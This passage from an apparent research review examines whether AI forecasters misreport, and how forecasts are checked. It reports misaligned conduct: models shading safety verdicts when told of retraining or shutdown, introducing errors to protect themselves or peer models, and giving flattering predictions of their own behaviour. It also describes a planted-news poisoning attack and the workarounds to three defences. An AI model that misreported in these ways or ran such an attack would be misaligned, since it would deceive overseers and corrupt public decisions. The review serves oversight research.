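At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and scored the information in the messages at 0.170. The researchers then decoded each type of message separately, reading a stated interval as its midpoint, and got six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. They calculated the percentages above by comparing the text of each message directly with the correct boundaries.

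Another decoder failed on the ordinary messages because it converted text into numerical summaries of meaning, which do not preserve the value of a written number. Messages that disclosed nearly everything therefore appeared to contain almost no information. A decision-making body that used software to judge whether an AI adviser was evasive could make the same mistake. Reading a sample of the original messages is an easy safeguard.

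### Telling a model how its answer will be used

A model may change its answer when the prompt states the purpose of a question, even if the model has no stake in the result. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's business sentiment for a given month on a scale from −1 to 1. In a second prompt, they added one sentence to explain that the score would later help predict that month's stock returns.

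Each month, the researchers ranked the companies by score and compared the stock returns of the top and bottom fifths. The table shows the average monthly gap before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

| Period | Purpose not disclosed | Purpose disclosed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 1.069% | 1.552% | 0.483 points |
| After the cutoff | 2.239% | 2.269% | 0.030 points |

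The extra sentence made the scores better predictors only for months that the training data could have covered. Cao and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from patterns the model had learned from that period, not from a better reading of the transcripts. They found a similar contrast when they used scores for competitive pressure to predict company earnings.

They say that the effect requires no intent, and compare it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. This is more plausible than strategy, because the model had nothing to gain from a successful prediction. Mentioning stock returns may also have been enough by itself to bring out what the model remembered about them. A third prompt that mentioned returns, but said that nobody would use the score to predict them, would have helped to distinguish this effect of memory from sycophancy.

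GPT-4o-mini's answers changed with their stated use even though it had no stake in the outcome. If a model answers a question differently when a decision is attached, the difference is therefore weak evidence of strategic misreporting.

### Bias that depends on how a question is put

Models can also give inconsistent probabilities when nothing is at stake. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. They define the skew, in percentage points, as

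P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and call a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism. A model that gives a start-up a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure has a skew of +10.

Across 60 scenarios, fourteen models had positive average skews, from 4.2 to 16.6. Two of Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative average skews of −5.1 and −7.7, respectively. When a scenario stated the relevant probability, the models repeated it and the skew disappeared.

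"Optimism" is a misleading name for this measure because the formula adds the two answers and subtracts 100, which treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 80% and failure 20% has a skew of zero, however unlikely success is. A positive skew suggests that the model tends to overstate whichever outcome the question names. For example, GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average of about 57% and failure about 56%, which Cho and Koshiyama attribute to inflation of both answers.

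They link the skew to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, by comparing eleven models before and after it. The skew fell in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points. It rose in all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points, though two of these gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training. Developers' post-training methods can evidently shift a model's probabilities a long way in either direction without anyone intending it.

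This kind of bias could easily be mistaken for shading. Suppose a developer asks a model for its chance of failing a safety test and gets 12%, then asks for its chance of passing and gets 95%. The second answer implies a 5% risk of failure, so the model may seem to be shading its forecast, but a skew of +7 would produce the same gap. Every question in a test for shading should therefore name the same outcome. Averaging the two failure risks, which gives 8.5% here, also removes the distortion if it inflates both answers equally.

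The type of question matters too. In a pilot, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. For six of the models, the two ratings added up to less than 100 on average. So a correction estimated from a model's forecasts may be wrong for its recommendations.

### Reports that decide how a model is treated

In the closest test of reports that affect how a model is treated, models gave verdicts rather than forecasts. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether other models' answers were safe. They kept the answers the same but varied what they told the judges about the consequences. In one version, they mentioned none. In the others, they said that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions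 of users.

The judges became slightly more lenient. The largest effect on the safety questions came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful answers. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when told of no consequences, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and type of consequence across two sets of safety questions. The paper's detailed results give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points, but all are in the lenient direction.

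Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter, and they interpret the leniency as trained conflict avoidance rather than calculation. But a judge that favoured the model under evaluation would also be lenient in all three cases, since a good score helps that model. The experiment also had no control with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so any added text might have had some effect. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. This makes deliberate strategy less likely, but a model does not always write down what influences it.

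Other experiments provide more direct evidence that models sometimes misreport to protect themselves or each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found protective behaviour in all eight models tested. This behaviour included strategically introducing errors into answers. The answers show the kind of tendency assumed in the safety-test example, although they were not probability forecasts.

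### Models forecasting their own behaviour

A developer that asks a model how likely it is to fail a safety test assumes that the model knows something about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this assumption on nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. For example, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates. The table shows the correlation (1 would be perfect) between predicted and measured rates, averaged over nine sets of tests.

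| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

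A developer would learn more about how a model behaves by testing competing models than by asking the model to predict its own behavior. Large frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves.

The models' predictions about themselves stood out mainly for being flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, they predicted a lower rate for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they saw the questions. On PropensityBench, a test of harmful behaviour, the models predicted that they would almost never misbehave, and their predictions were 42 points too low on average.

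A model that conceals its true rate and a model that doesn't know it would give the same low figure to a developer deciding whether to restrict the model. Blandfort and Pawar say that their experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, but ignorance fits their results better. To conceal its true rate, a model would have to know it, and the correlations suggest that the models mostly did not. Letting them answer anonymously or deniably did not generally improve their predictions. The wording of the question also matters. A model asked what it would do tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", but when asked about AI agents in general, it estimates a frequency. Asking the general question removes much of the flattering bias, and the answers are at least as accurate.

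Blandfort and Pawar also tried training four models on records of their own behaviour. The training made the models better at predicting the tendency they were trained on, but it also changed that tendency. A Llama model changed most, and its predictions afterwards partly described how it had behaved before the training. A Gemma model hardly changed, so its predictions came close to a fixed point after one round. In this experiment the outcome changed because of the training rather than the forecast, but a developer that retrains a model to predict its own behaviour better will face the same circularity.

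Models also judge their own abilities poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write short programs. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and each model could fulfill about half of its contracts. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its earlier attempts fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found systematic overconfidence on multi-step tasks.

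The models' overconfidence in the contract experiment was probably sincere. Their decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so they acted as if they believed their forecasts, and they earned less as a result. A model that was only exaggerating to impress someone would have declined the contracts it expected to fail.

### The missing experiment

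A better test of strategic misreporting would let a forecast affect its own outcome and vary the direction of the effect. Suppose a model publishes a probability, a simulated public reacts, and a computer draws the outcome from the resulting probability. The researchers tell the model how strongly its report affects the event and that they will grade the report with a Brier score. As in the inflation example, the honest answer is 70%.

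| Change in the true probability per unit of change in the report | Honest report | Report with the best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| +0.375 | 70% | 100% |
| −0.375 | 70% | 65.7% |

A model that maximized its score would raise its report in one of the last two cases and lower it in the other, while a model that became more confident whenever a prompt mentioned publication would raise it in both. The researchers could add questions with an honest answer of 30%, for which the best reports are 0% and 34.3%. If the model overstated the probability of whatever event the question named, all its answers would be too high.

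The researchers would also need to measure the model's belief separately from its report. They could show the published figure to a fresh copy of the model and ask it for a forecast that nobody else will see. If the model published 100% and the copy answered 81%, which is the true probability once the 100% forecast has been published, the model probably did not believe its published figure.

A model's decisions may also indicate its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented the same choice in three equivalent ways: with a probability threshold, with penalties for each kind of error, and as a bet. The probability at which weaker models acted varied with the presentation, while the strongest models were largely consistent. Bets are therefore a better guide to the beliefs of the strongest models than to those of weaker ones. The strongest models are also the most likely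 to be capable of strategic misreporting.

The researchers could apply the same reversal to the model's own treatment. In half the trials, they could tell the model that its developer will restrict any system that reports a risk of 10% or more. In the other half, they could tell it that the developer will restrict any system that reports a lower risk, because the developer wants to keep studying the riskier ones. A model trying to avoid restriction would give lower figures in the first case than in the second, while a model that only reacted to the word "restrict" would give similar figures in both.

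As in the cheap-talk study, the researchers should test separately whether the model can work out the best report when asked and whether it uses that report unprompted. If a model trained only on settled questions used it unprompted, that would confirm one of the routes to steering that Hudson describes, in which a forecaster begins to exploit its influence once it knows it has some.

Honest reports in such an experiment would be weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test might report honestly there but distort its forecasts in real use. It might also treat the stated payoffs as the rules of a game and exaggerate more than it would when advising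 a real hospital. A more natural test could use an ordinary forecasting service. On questions where influencing people would do no harm, the service could publish a random half of the forecasts, tell the model in advance which half, and compare the published forecasts with the unpublished ones.

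## Records of AI forecasts in use

Public bodies use AI forecasts to help set interest rates, track epidemics, staff hospitals and warn of hurricanes. Most of these forecasts come from models built to predict one kind of outcome, not from general-purpose language models, and people still make the decisions.

### Public bodies that use AI forecasts

Since the end of 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model to help prepare monetary policy, according to Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*. The model uses 60 economic variables to estimate a likely range for inflation. ECB economists compare this range with the bank's main projection. If the projection lies near the bottom of the range, they see a risk that inflation will be higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the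 range lay mostly or entirely above the projection for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Core inflation then turned out to be 0.2 percentage points higher than projected.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines many teams' forecasts of flu hospital admissions into one. For the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, 29 groups supplied 37 forecasts, including one from a Google AI team. The combined forecast has been among the best every year, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*.

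In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve forecasting programs during the 2025–26 season. The programs' combined forecasts matched or beat the CDC's for flu, Covid-19 and another respiratory virus. Choosing programs by score can favour those that exploit flaws in the scoring, which the researchers prevented by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. Such exploitation would be a fault in program selection, not a strategic report to a health agency.

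Bed managers and other hospital planners in England use an AI tool that forecasts emergency admissions (NHS England, *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice*). In December 2025 it had 170 monthly active users across 50 organisations (UK government, *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*). NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that the tool is about twice as accurate as a baseline model.

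The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real-time forecasting in 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to 72 hours in advance. The model was ahead again in early September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Human forecasters still write the official forecast and use the AI models as guidance.

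| Public body | What the AI model forecasts | Who sees the forecasts | How people check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Inflation in the current or next quarter | Staff; economists published a selection afterwards | Comparison with later inflation |
| CDC | Flu admissions up to about two weeks ahead | The public, with each team named | Researchers score past seasons |
| English hospitals | Emergency admissions one to three weeks ahead | Health service planners | Users compare past forecasts with admissions |
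| National Hurricane Center | Storm paths and strength up to five days ahead | The public | Yearly report with errors for each model |

Forecasts do not affect hurricanes, so a good record of forecasting them is evidence of skill. People do react to forecasts of flu and inflation, but these forecasts look only weeks or months ahead, which leaves little time for a reaction to change the outcome. A good record of forecasting hospital admissions is harder to interpret. A hospital that expects many emergencies might open extra beds, then admit patients it would otherwise have sent home. The forecast would then be accurate partly because the hospital acted on it.

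### Telling foresight from influence

Suppose a model gives each of a hundred firms an 80% chance of defaulting on its loans, and eighty of them default. Each firm may have had an 80% chance from the start, or it may have had a 50% chance that rose to 80% because lenders who read the forecast charged it more interest. The record is the same in both cases, because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast.

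This problem is especially difficult in medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment, they can't tell from the outcome whether that decision caused the death or the death was unavoidable. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts both cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because in both the forecast affected how the patient died.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

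van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most.

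Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the first group would still survive, but only 20 of the second. The model learned from the years when everyone received radiotherapy, so it forecasts survival chances of 60% and 40%. The hospital treats only patients whose forecast chance is above 50%.

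Doctors often judge such models by discrimination, or how well the forecasts separate patients who survive from those who die. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model in use, after retraining |
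|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet both measures of accuracy improve. Withdrawing treatment widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so they become easier to tell apart. It also makes outcomes more predictable for patients with fast-growing tumours.

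A calibration check would reveal the error at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. In their simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that changes who receives treatment can stay well calibrated only if the treatment makes no difference to those patients. But a hospital could mistake the error for ordinary drift in its data and retrain the model. The retrained model would correctly forecast 20% survival, and its forecast would keep patients with fast-growing tumours off treatment.

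A hospital that judges models by their discrimination in use could drop a helpful model as well as keep a harmful one. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 in 100 high-risk patients and 10 in 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The hospital then uses a model to find the high-risk patients and treats them, which halves their rate to 20 in 100. The model's discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart-attack rates are now closer.

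van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful models with good discrimination do not require extreme treatment effects. Their result does not establish how often hospitals use such models. Doctors do use some survival scores to decide whom not to treat, such as the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, but that alone doesn't mean the score harms patients.

A rule of this kind can also stay in use after the evidence for it is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of stem-cell transplant patients. If a model predicts poor survival for them, a hospital may deny them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The machine may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital will not find out because it no longer uses the machine to treat them.

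The best way to measure the harm is to randomly give the model to some doctors and not others. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive if their doctors had the model, and 50% if they didn't. Where a trial is impossible, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Another way to measure the influence of forecasts is to seal some of them until the outcome is known.

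The radiotherapy model only fits past records, so it is not strategic. But a model that deliberately steered doctors towards predictable deaths could leave the same record of forecasts and outcomes. Comparing forecasts with outcomes therefore can't establish whether an AI forecaster is strategic, just as it couldn't show what Federal Reserve members believed.

### Consulting several models

Asking several AI models gives a deciding body less protection when the models rely on the same evidence. Suppose the body starts from even odds, and three models each give an event a 90% chance. If each relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a chance of about 99.9%. If all three based their forecasts on the same articles and reached the same conclusion, the chance would still be 90%.

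*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how independent AI models' forecasts are, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers were already known, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw only each question and its background. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human crowds, and concludes that the three models act like a single noisy oracle.

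By the standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2. Spiro gives a figure of 1.3, which is actually the limit for any number of models.

However, the correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters judge events that each have a 50% chance, and their forecasts typically stray from 50% by 20 percentage points, in unrelated directions. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't.

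The direction of the models' errors is better evidence that they share mistakes. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This fits Cho and Koshiyama's finding that many models overstate the probability of whichever outcome a question names. Averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove this shared error. The models date from 2024 and could not search the news, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

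Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' biases. For each of five topics, he measured how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes". Across the topics, the correlation between their biases was 0.87 for questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and −0.28 for those settled afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned biases people already had, and that experienced forecasters may since have corrected for them.

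The fall from 0.87 to −0.28 is weak evidence for either idea. With only five topics, chance could easily produce a change of this size, and the change was not significant in Spiro's test (*p* = 0.92). The later figure also depends heavily on technology, a topic with only eight questions after the release. Without that topic, the correlation is +0.41.

A second test followed 179 questions that were open before and after the release. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but no more than expected if both were moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out that people copied the models.

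An organization that wants independent opinions would do better to combine different kinds of forecasters. AI weather models and older physics-based models make different types of errors, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, so hurricane forecasters learn more from using both. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) recommends building diversity into combined epidemic forecasts for the same reason. Agreement among similar language models doesn't rule out that they are shading their forecasts, because similar training could have biased them all in the same direction.

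### Planted news

Models that search the news are also vulnerable because anyone can publish an article. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested whether an outsider could move forecasts this way. They used 500 settled questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Their forecasters, built on small open models, searched the archive, kept the articles that seemed most relevant, and gave a probability. The researchers then added false articles written by a language model to support a chosen answer.

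The table gives the share of forecasts that crossed 50% in the intended direction when the articles supported "yes". It counts only forecasts that started on the other side.

| False articles added | Forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

Some of these forecasts would have crossed 50% without the false articles. Running the same forecaster twice with no added articles moved 12% of forecasts across 50%, and adding five balanced articles moved 30% from "no" to "yes". The share that moved from "no" to "yes" was therefore about 44 percentage points higher with five false articles than with five balanced ones. In one case, the false articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

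The forecasters treated repeated claims as independent confirmation. The same articles moved their forecasts by about 21 points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. A stricter relevance filter made forecasts more accurate on genuine news but easier to manipulate, because it removed genuine articles faster than false ones.

Lu and Zhang tried three defences and found a way around each:

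- Accepting only well-known publishers stopped articles from obscure websites, but not articles that falsely carried a well-known publisher's name.
- Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median worked against one false article. Against five, 52% of forecasts still crossed.
- Filtering out text that looked machine-written removed every false article at first. When the language model varied its wording more, 67% of forecasts crossed despite the filter.

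Asking a second model would not solve the problem either, because the false articles also worked on a forecaster from a different model family. Five false articles moved 76% of that forecaster's forecasts that could cross.

The forecasters in this experiment performed poorly even without interference. Only 15% of the events happened, and always forecasting 15% would have produced a better Brier score (0.127) than any of them achieved. Larger models may be more sceptical. The researchers put the articles directly into a private archive, whereas a real manipulator would need a search system to find them. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it on a public body.

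In this experiment, the forecaster reports what it concludes from the evidence, but an outsider who wants a particular decision plants false articles in that evidence. Unlike Boutilier's weather forecaster, who risks a worse score by lying, the outsider is not scored. Rewarding the forecaster more for accuracy would help only if the forecaster learned to recognise false articles.

People can also mislead a model that makes forecasts about them. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who knows that a hospital gives extra follow-up care to people at high risk of readmission. The patient might exaggerate symptoms at discharge to get that care.

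### No documented case of strategic misreporting in use

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a deployed AI forecaster misreporting its belief to influence a decision or its own treatment. This is weak evidence that deployed forecasters are honest. Most of the models that public bodies describe using have no beliefs separate from their outputs, so their record is a poor guide to language models that can reason about their audience. The published checks compare forecasts only with outcomes, so they provide no independent evidence of what a model believed.

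## Oversight beyond the scoring rule

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that an AI forecaster is inaccurate, but not that it is misreporting. Zero-sum scoring and randomised decisions change the forecaster's incentives. Decision-makers can also withhold some forecasts, audit them, compare related forecasts, limit what the forecaster knows, or inspect how it reached its answer. A forecaster may misreport to improve its accuracy, influence the decision, or change how it is treated, and few of these checks work equally well against all three motives.

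### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence an event if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a design on this fact, which they call a counterfactual oracle. With a 5% chance of sealing, it works like this:

1. The oracle answers a question.
2. A random draw seals the answer one time in twenty.
3. If the draw seals the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
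4. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by reporting the probability that the event would have if the answer went unread. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

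In the inflation example, suppose people who see no forecast behave as they would after a 50% forecast, which makes the true probability 66%. The oracle reports 66%, whereas under ordinary Brier scoring it would report 76.7%. When people read the 66% forecast, the true probability rises to 69.2%. The forecast is then 3.2 percentage points too low, but the oracle did not choose it to influence inflation.

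The method requires many questions. Ye and colleagues trained their forecaster on 1,028 settled events. A developer who sealed 5% of answers would need about 20,600 live questions to get as many scored answers, and users would go without an answer to about 1,028 of them. Out of 1,000 questions, only 50 would be scored. If each event had a 70% chance of happening, the share that happened among those 50 would typically differ from 70% by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for all 1,000.

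Sealing can also strengthen the second motive. Recall the forecaster with a stake of 0.1 in a higher report, which exaggerated by five points when every forecast was scored. If only 5% of its forecasts affect its score and the other 95% affect the decision, its best report exceeds its belief by

0.95 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.05) = 0.95,

or 95 points. A forecaster that believed 40% would report 100%. Multiplying each score by twenty brings the exaggeration back to just under five points, but no lower. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee covers an oracle that cares only about its reward.

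### When the sealed world differs from the real one

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that if a forecast assumes nobody will read it, anyone who reads it knows that assumption is false. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment illustrates this. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the prediction, but not when people did. By their formula, even a perfectly trained network would miss the actual profit by 30% of its prediction when people saw it.

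Sometimes the mismatch is useful. In the epidemic example, the chance of a wave is 80% without distancing and 25% with it. If officials would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle reports 80%, and officials who read this impose distancing. The forecast is then wrong because the distancing it prompted lowers the chance to 25%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people want this kind of forecast when they ask an oracle to identify future risks.

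The result reverses if officials respond to a missing forecast by imposing distancing. The oracle then learns to report 25%, the chance of a wave with distancing. Officials who read that forecast do nothing, so the chance of a wave is 80%. The oracle's advice is dangerous even though it has no bad motive and a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is sealed.

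The choice of cases matters too. A hospital that sealed only routine questions would never score its forecaster on the serious ones, and a forecaster that recognised the routine questions could answer only those honestly. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing the training cases at random after the system has answered, so that any case might be used for training.

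The information in a sealed forecast can also leak. Rubi and Johannes point out that users who want an answer may ask again in different words, and the second answer can then influence the outcome used to score the first. Other oracles cause the same problem. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices and one seals its forecast, people still read the other's, so each oracle has to predict the effect of a forecast much like its own. Rubi and Johannes argue that the pair can end up at a fixed point, which the design was meant to avoid. If each company sealed 5% of its forecasts independently, both forecasts would be sealed for only one question in 400. If a shared random draw decided when both companies sealed, both would be sealed for the full 5% of questions.

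Two proposals avoid some of these drawbacks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes sealing forecasts only in the world model that the machine uses for planning, so users need not lose real answers. The forecasts then depend on how well the machine models a world in which its forecast goes unread. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range. Under a mild assumption about how readers react, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly updating that probability, which is 66% to 70% in the inflation example. The oracle does not have to choose between fixed points, but it must estimate how people would react to each possible range. Heitzig also notes that scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting ranges.

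### Keeping published forecasts out of training

Ordinary training also can't reward self-fulfilling forecasts if nobody reads them before the outcome is known. The forum post *problems with counterfactual oracles* describes a setup with "training" episodes, in which only a secure automated system sees the answer, and "use" episodes, in which people read the answer but the model doesn't learn.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict without pursuing goals. The plan forbids developers to choose between versions of the model by how accurate their released forecasts proved. This prevents selection from favoring versions that use their forecasts to steer outcomes. Outcomes influenced by published forecasts can enter a later training set, but only as ordinary observations.

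Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. They argue that both quantities are small, but they have not measured them. Their argument concerns harms that require either many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it does not cover the weather forecaster who moves a ceremony indoors with a single report of 41% instead of 30%.

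Removing the reward for influence also doesn't determine how a model will behave when its forecasts have influence. Rubi and Johannes note that a model trained on history might learn to predict either what will actually happen, including the effects of its forecast, or what would happen without a forecast.

### Using sealed forecasts to measure influence

Sealing forecasts at random lets researchers measure how much publication changes events, which they can't do from published forecasts alone. In the inflation example, 66% of events would happen after sealed forecasts and 69.2% after published ones. To detect this difference at two standard errors, researchers would need about 1,700 sealed forecasts and as many published ones. If only 5% of forecasts were sealed, they would need about 920 sealed forecasts and 18,400 in all. They would need far fewer to detect a strong effect. For example,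 a few dozen would be ample if published forecasts of a wave lowered its chance from 80% to 25%.

An honest forecast can also change events, so influence alone does not show misreporting. To test for misreporting, researchers would have to tell the forecaster in advance which forecasts people will read, then compare those with the ones people won't read. The counterfactual oracle requires that the forecaster not know in advance which answers will be sealed from readers, because it could then be honest only in those.

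### Audits

Chan studied forecasters who face a penalty if an audit finds that they misreported. The model includes two kinds of influence: drift, in which the true probability moves towards the forecast, and reversion, in which confident forecasts make the event less certain. Large misreports are easier to discover than small ones. In the simplest version, the expected penalty is

*c* × (report − original probability)²,

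where the original probability is the one before any forecast and *c* sets the severity.

Adding audits to a strictly proper scoring rule reduces misreporting but does not eliminate it. In the inflation example, a case of drift, the best report under the Brier score is 76.7% without audits. It falls to 72.5% with an audit weighted equally to the Brier score, and to 70.4% with one weighted ten times as heavily. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes 70% the best report. Like the Brier penalty, the audit penalty is negligible for a small exaggeration.

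Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary, subject to the audit penalty, instead of rewarding accuracy. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event, so honest reporting is its best strategy however small *c* is. This removes only the first motive. A forecaster with a stake *s* in a higher report would still exaggerate by *s*/(2*c*), just as it would under the Brier score.

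A harder problem is that the auditor may not be able to tell when a report is inaccurate. The penalty formula assumes that a report is more likely to fail an audit the further it is from the original probability, but Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the truth. Suppose the forecaster believes 70% but expects the auditor to arrive at 60%. It then minimises its penalty by reporting 60%, so the audit rewards agreement with the auditor. Using a second AI model as the auditor helps less if the two models make correlated errors.

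The original probability may also be the wrong target. In the election example, the favourite has a 70% chance without a confident forecast. Chan's rule rewards a report of 70%, but publishing it lowers the chance to 66.8%. A forecast of 67.5% would be accurate once published.

An auditor can look for evidence of what human forecasters believe. Chan gives the example of subpoenaing a financial institution's documents, but writes that it is less clear how to penalize an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from the model's reward in training, but the model would learn to avoid only the misreports that the auditor could detect.

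### Consistency checks

Related forecasts have to obey the laws of probability, and anyone can check this before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave these probabilities:

- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

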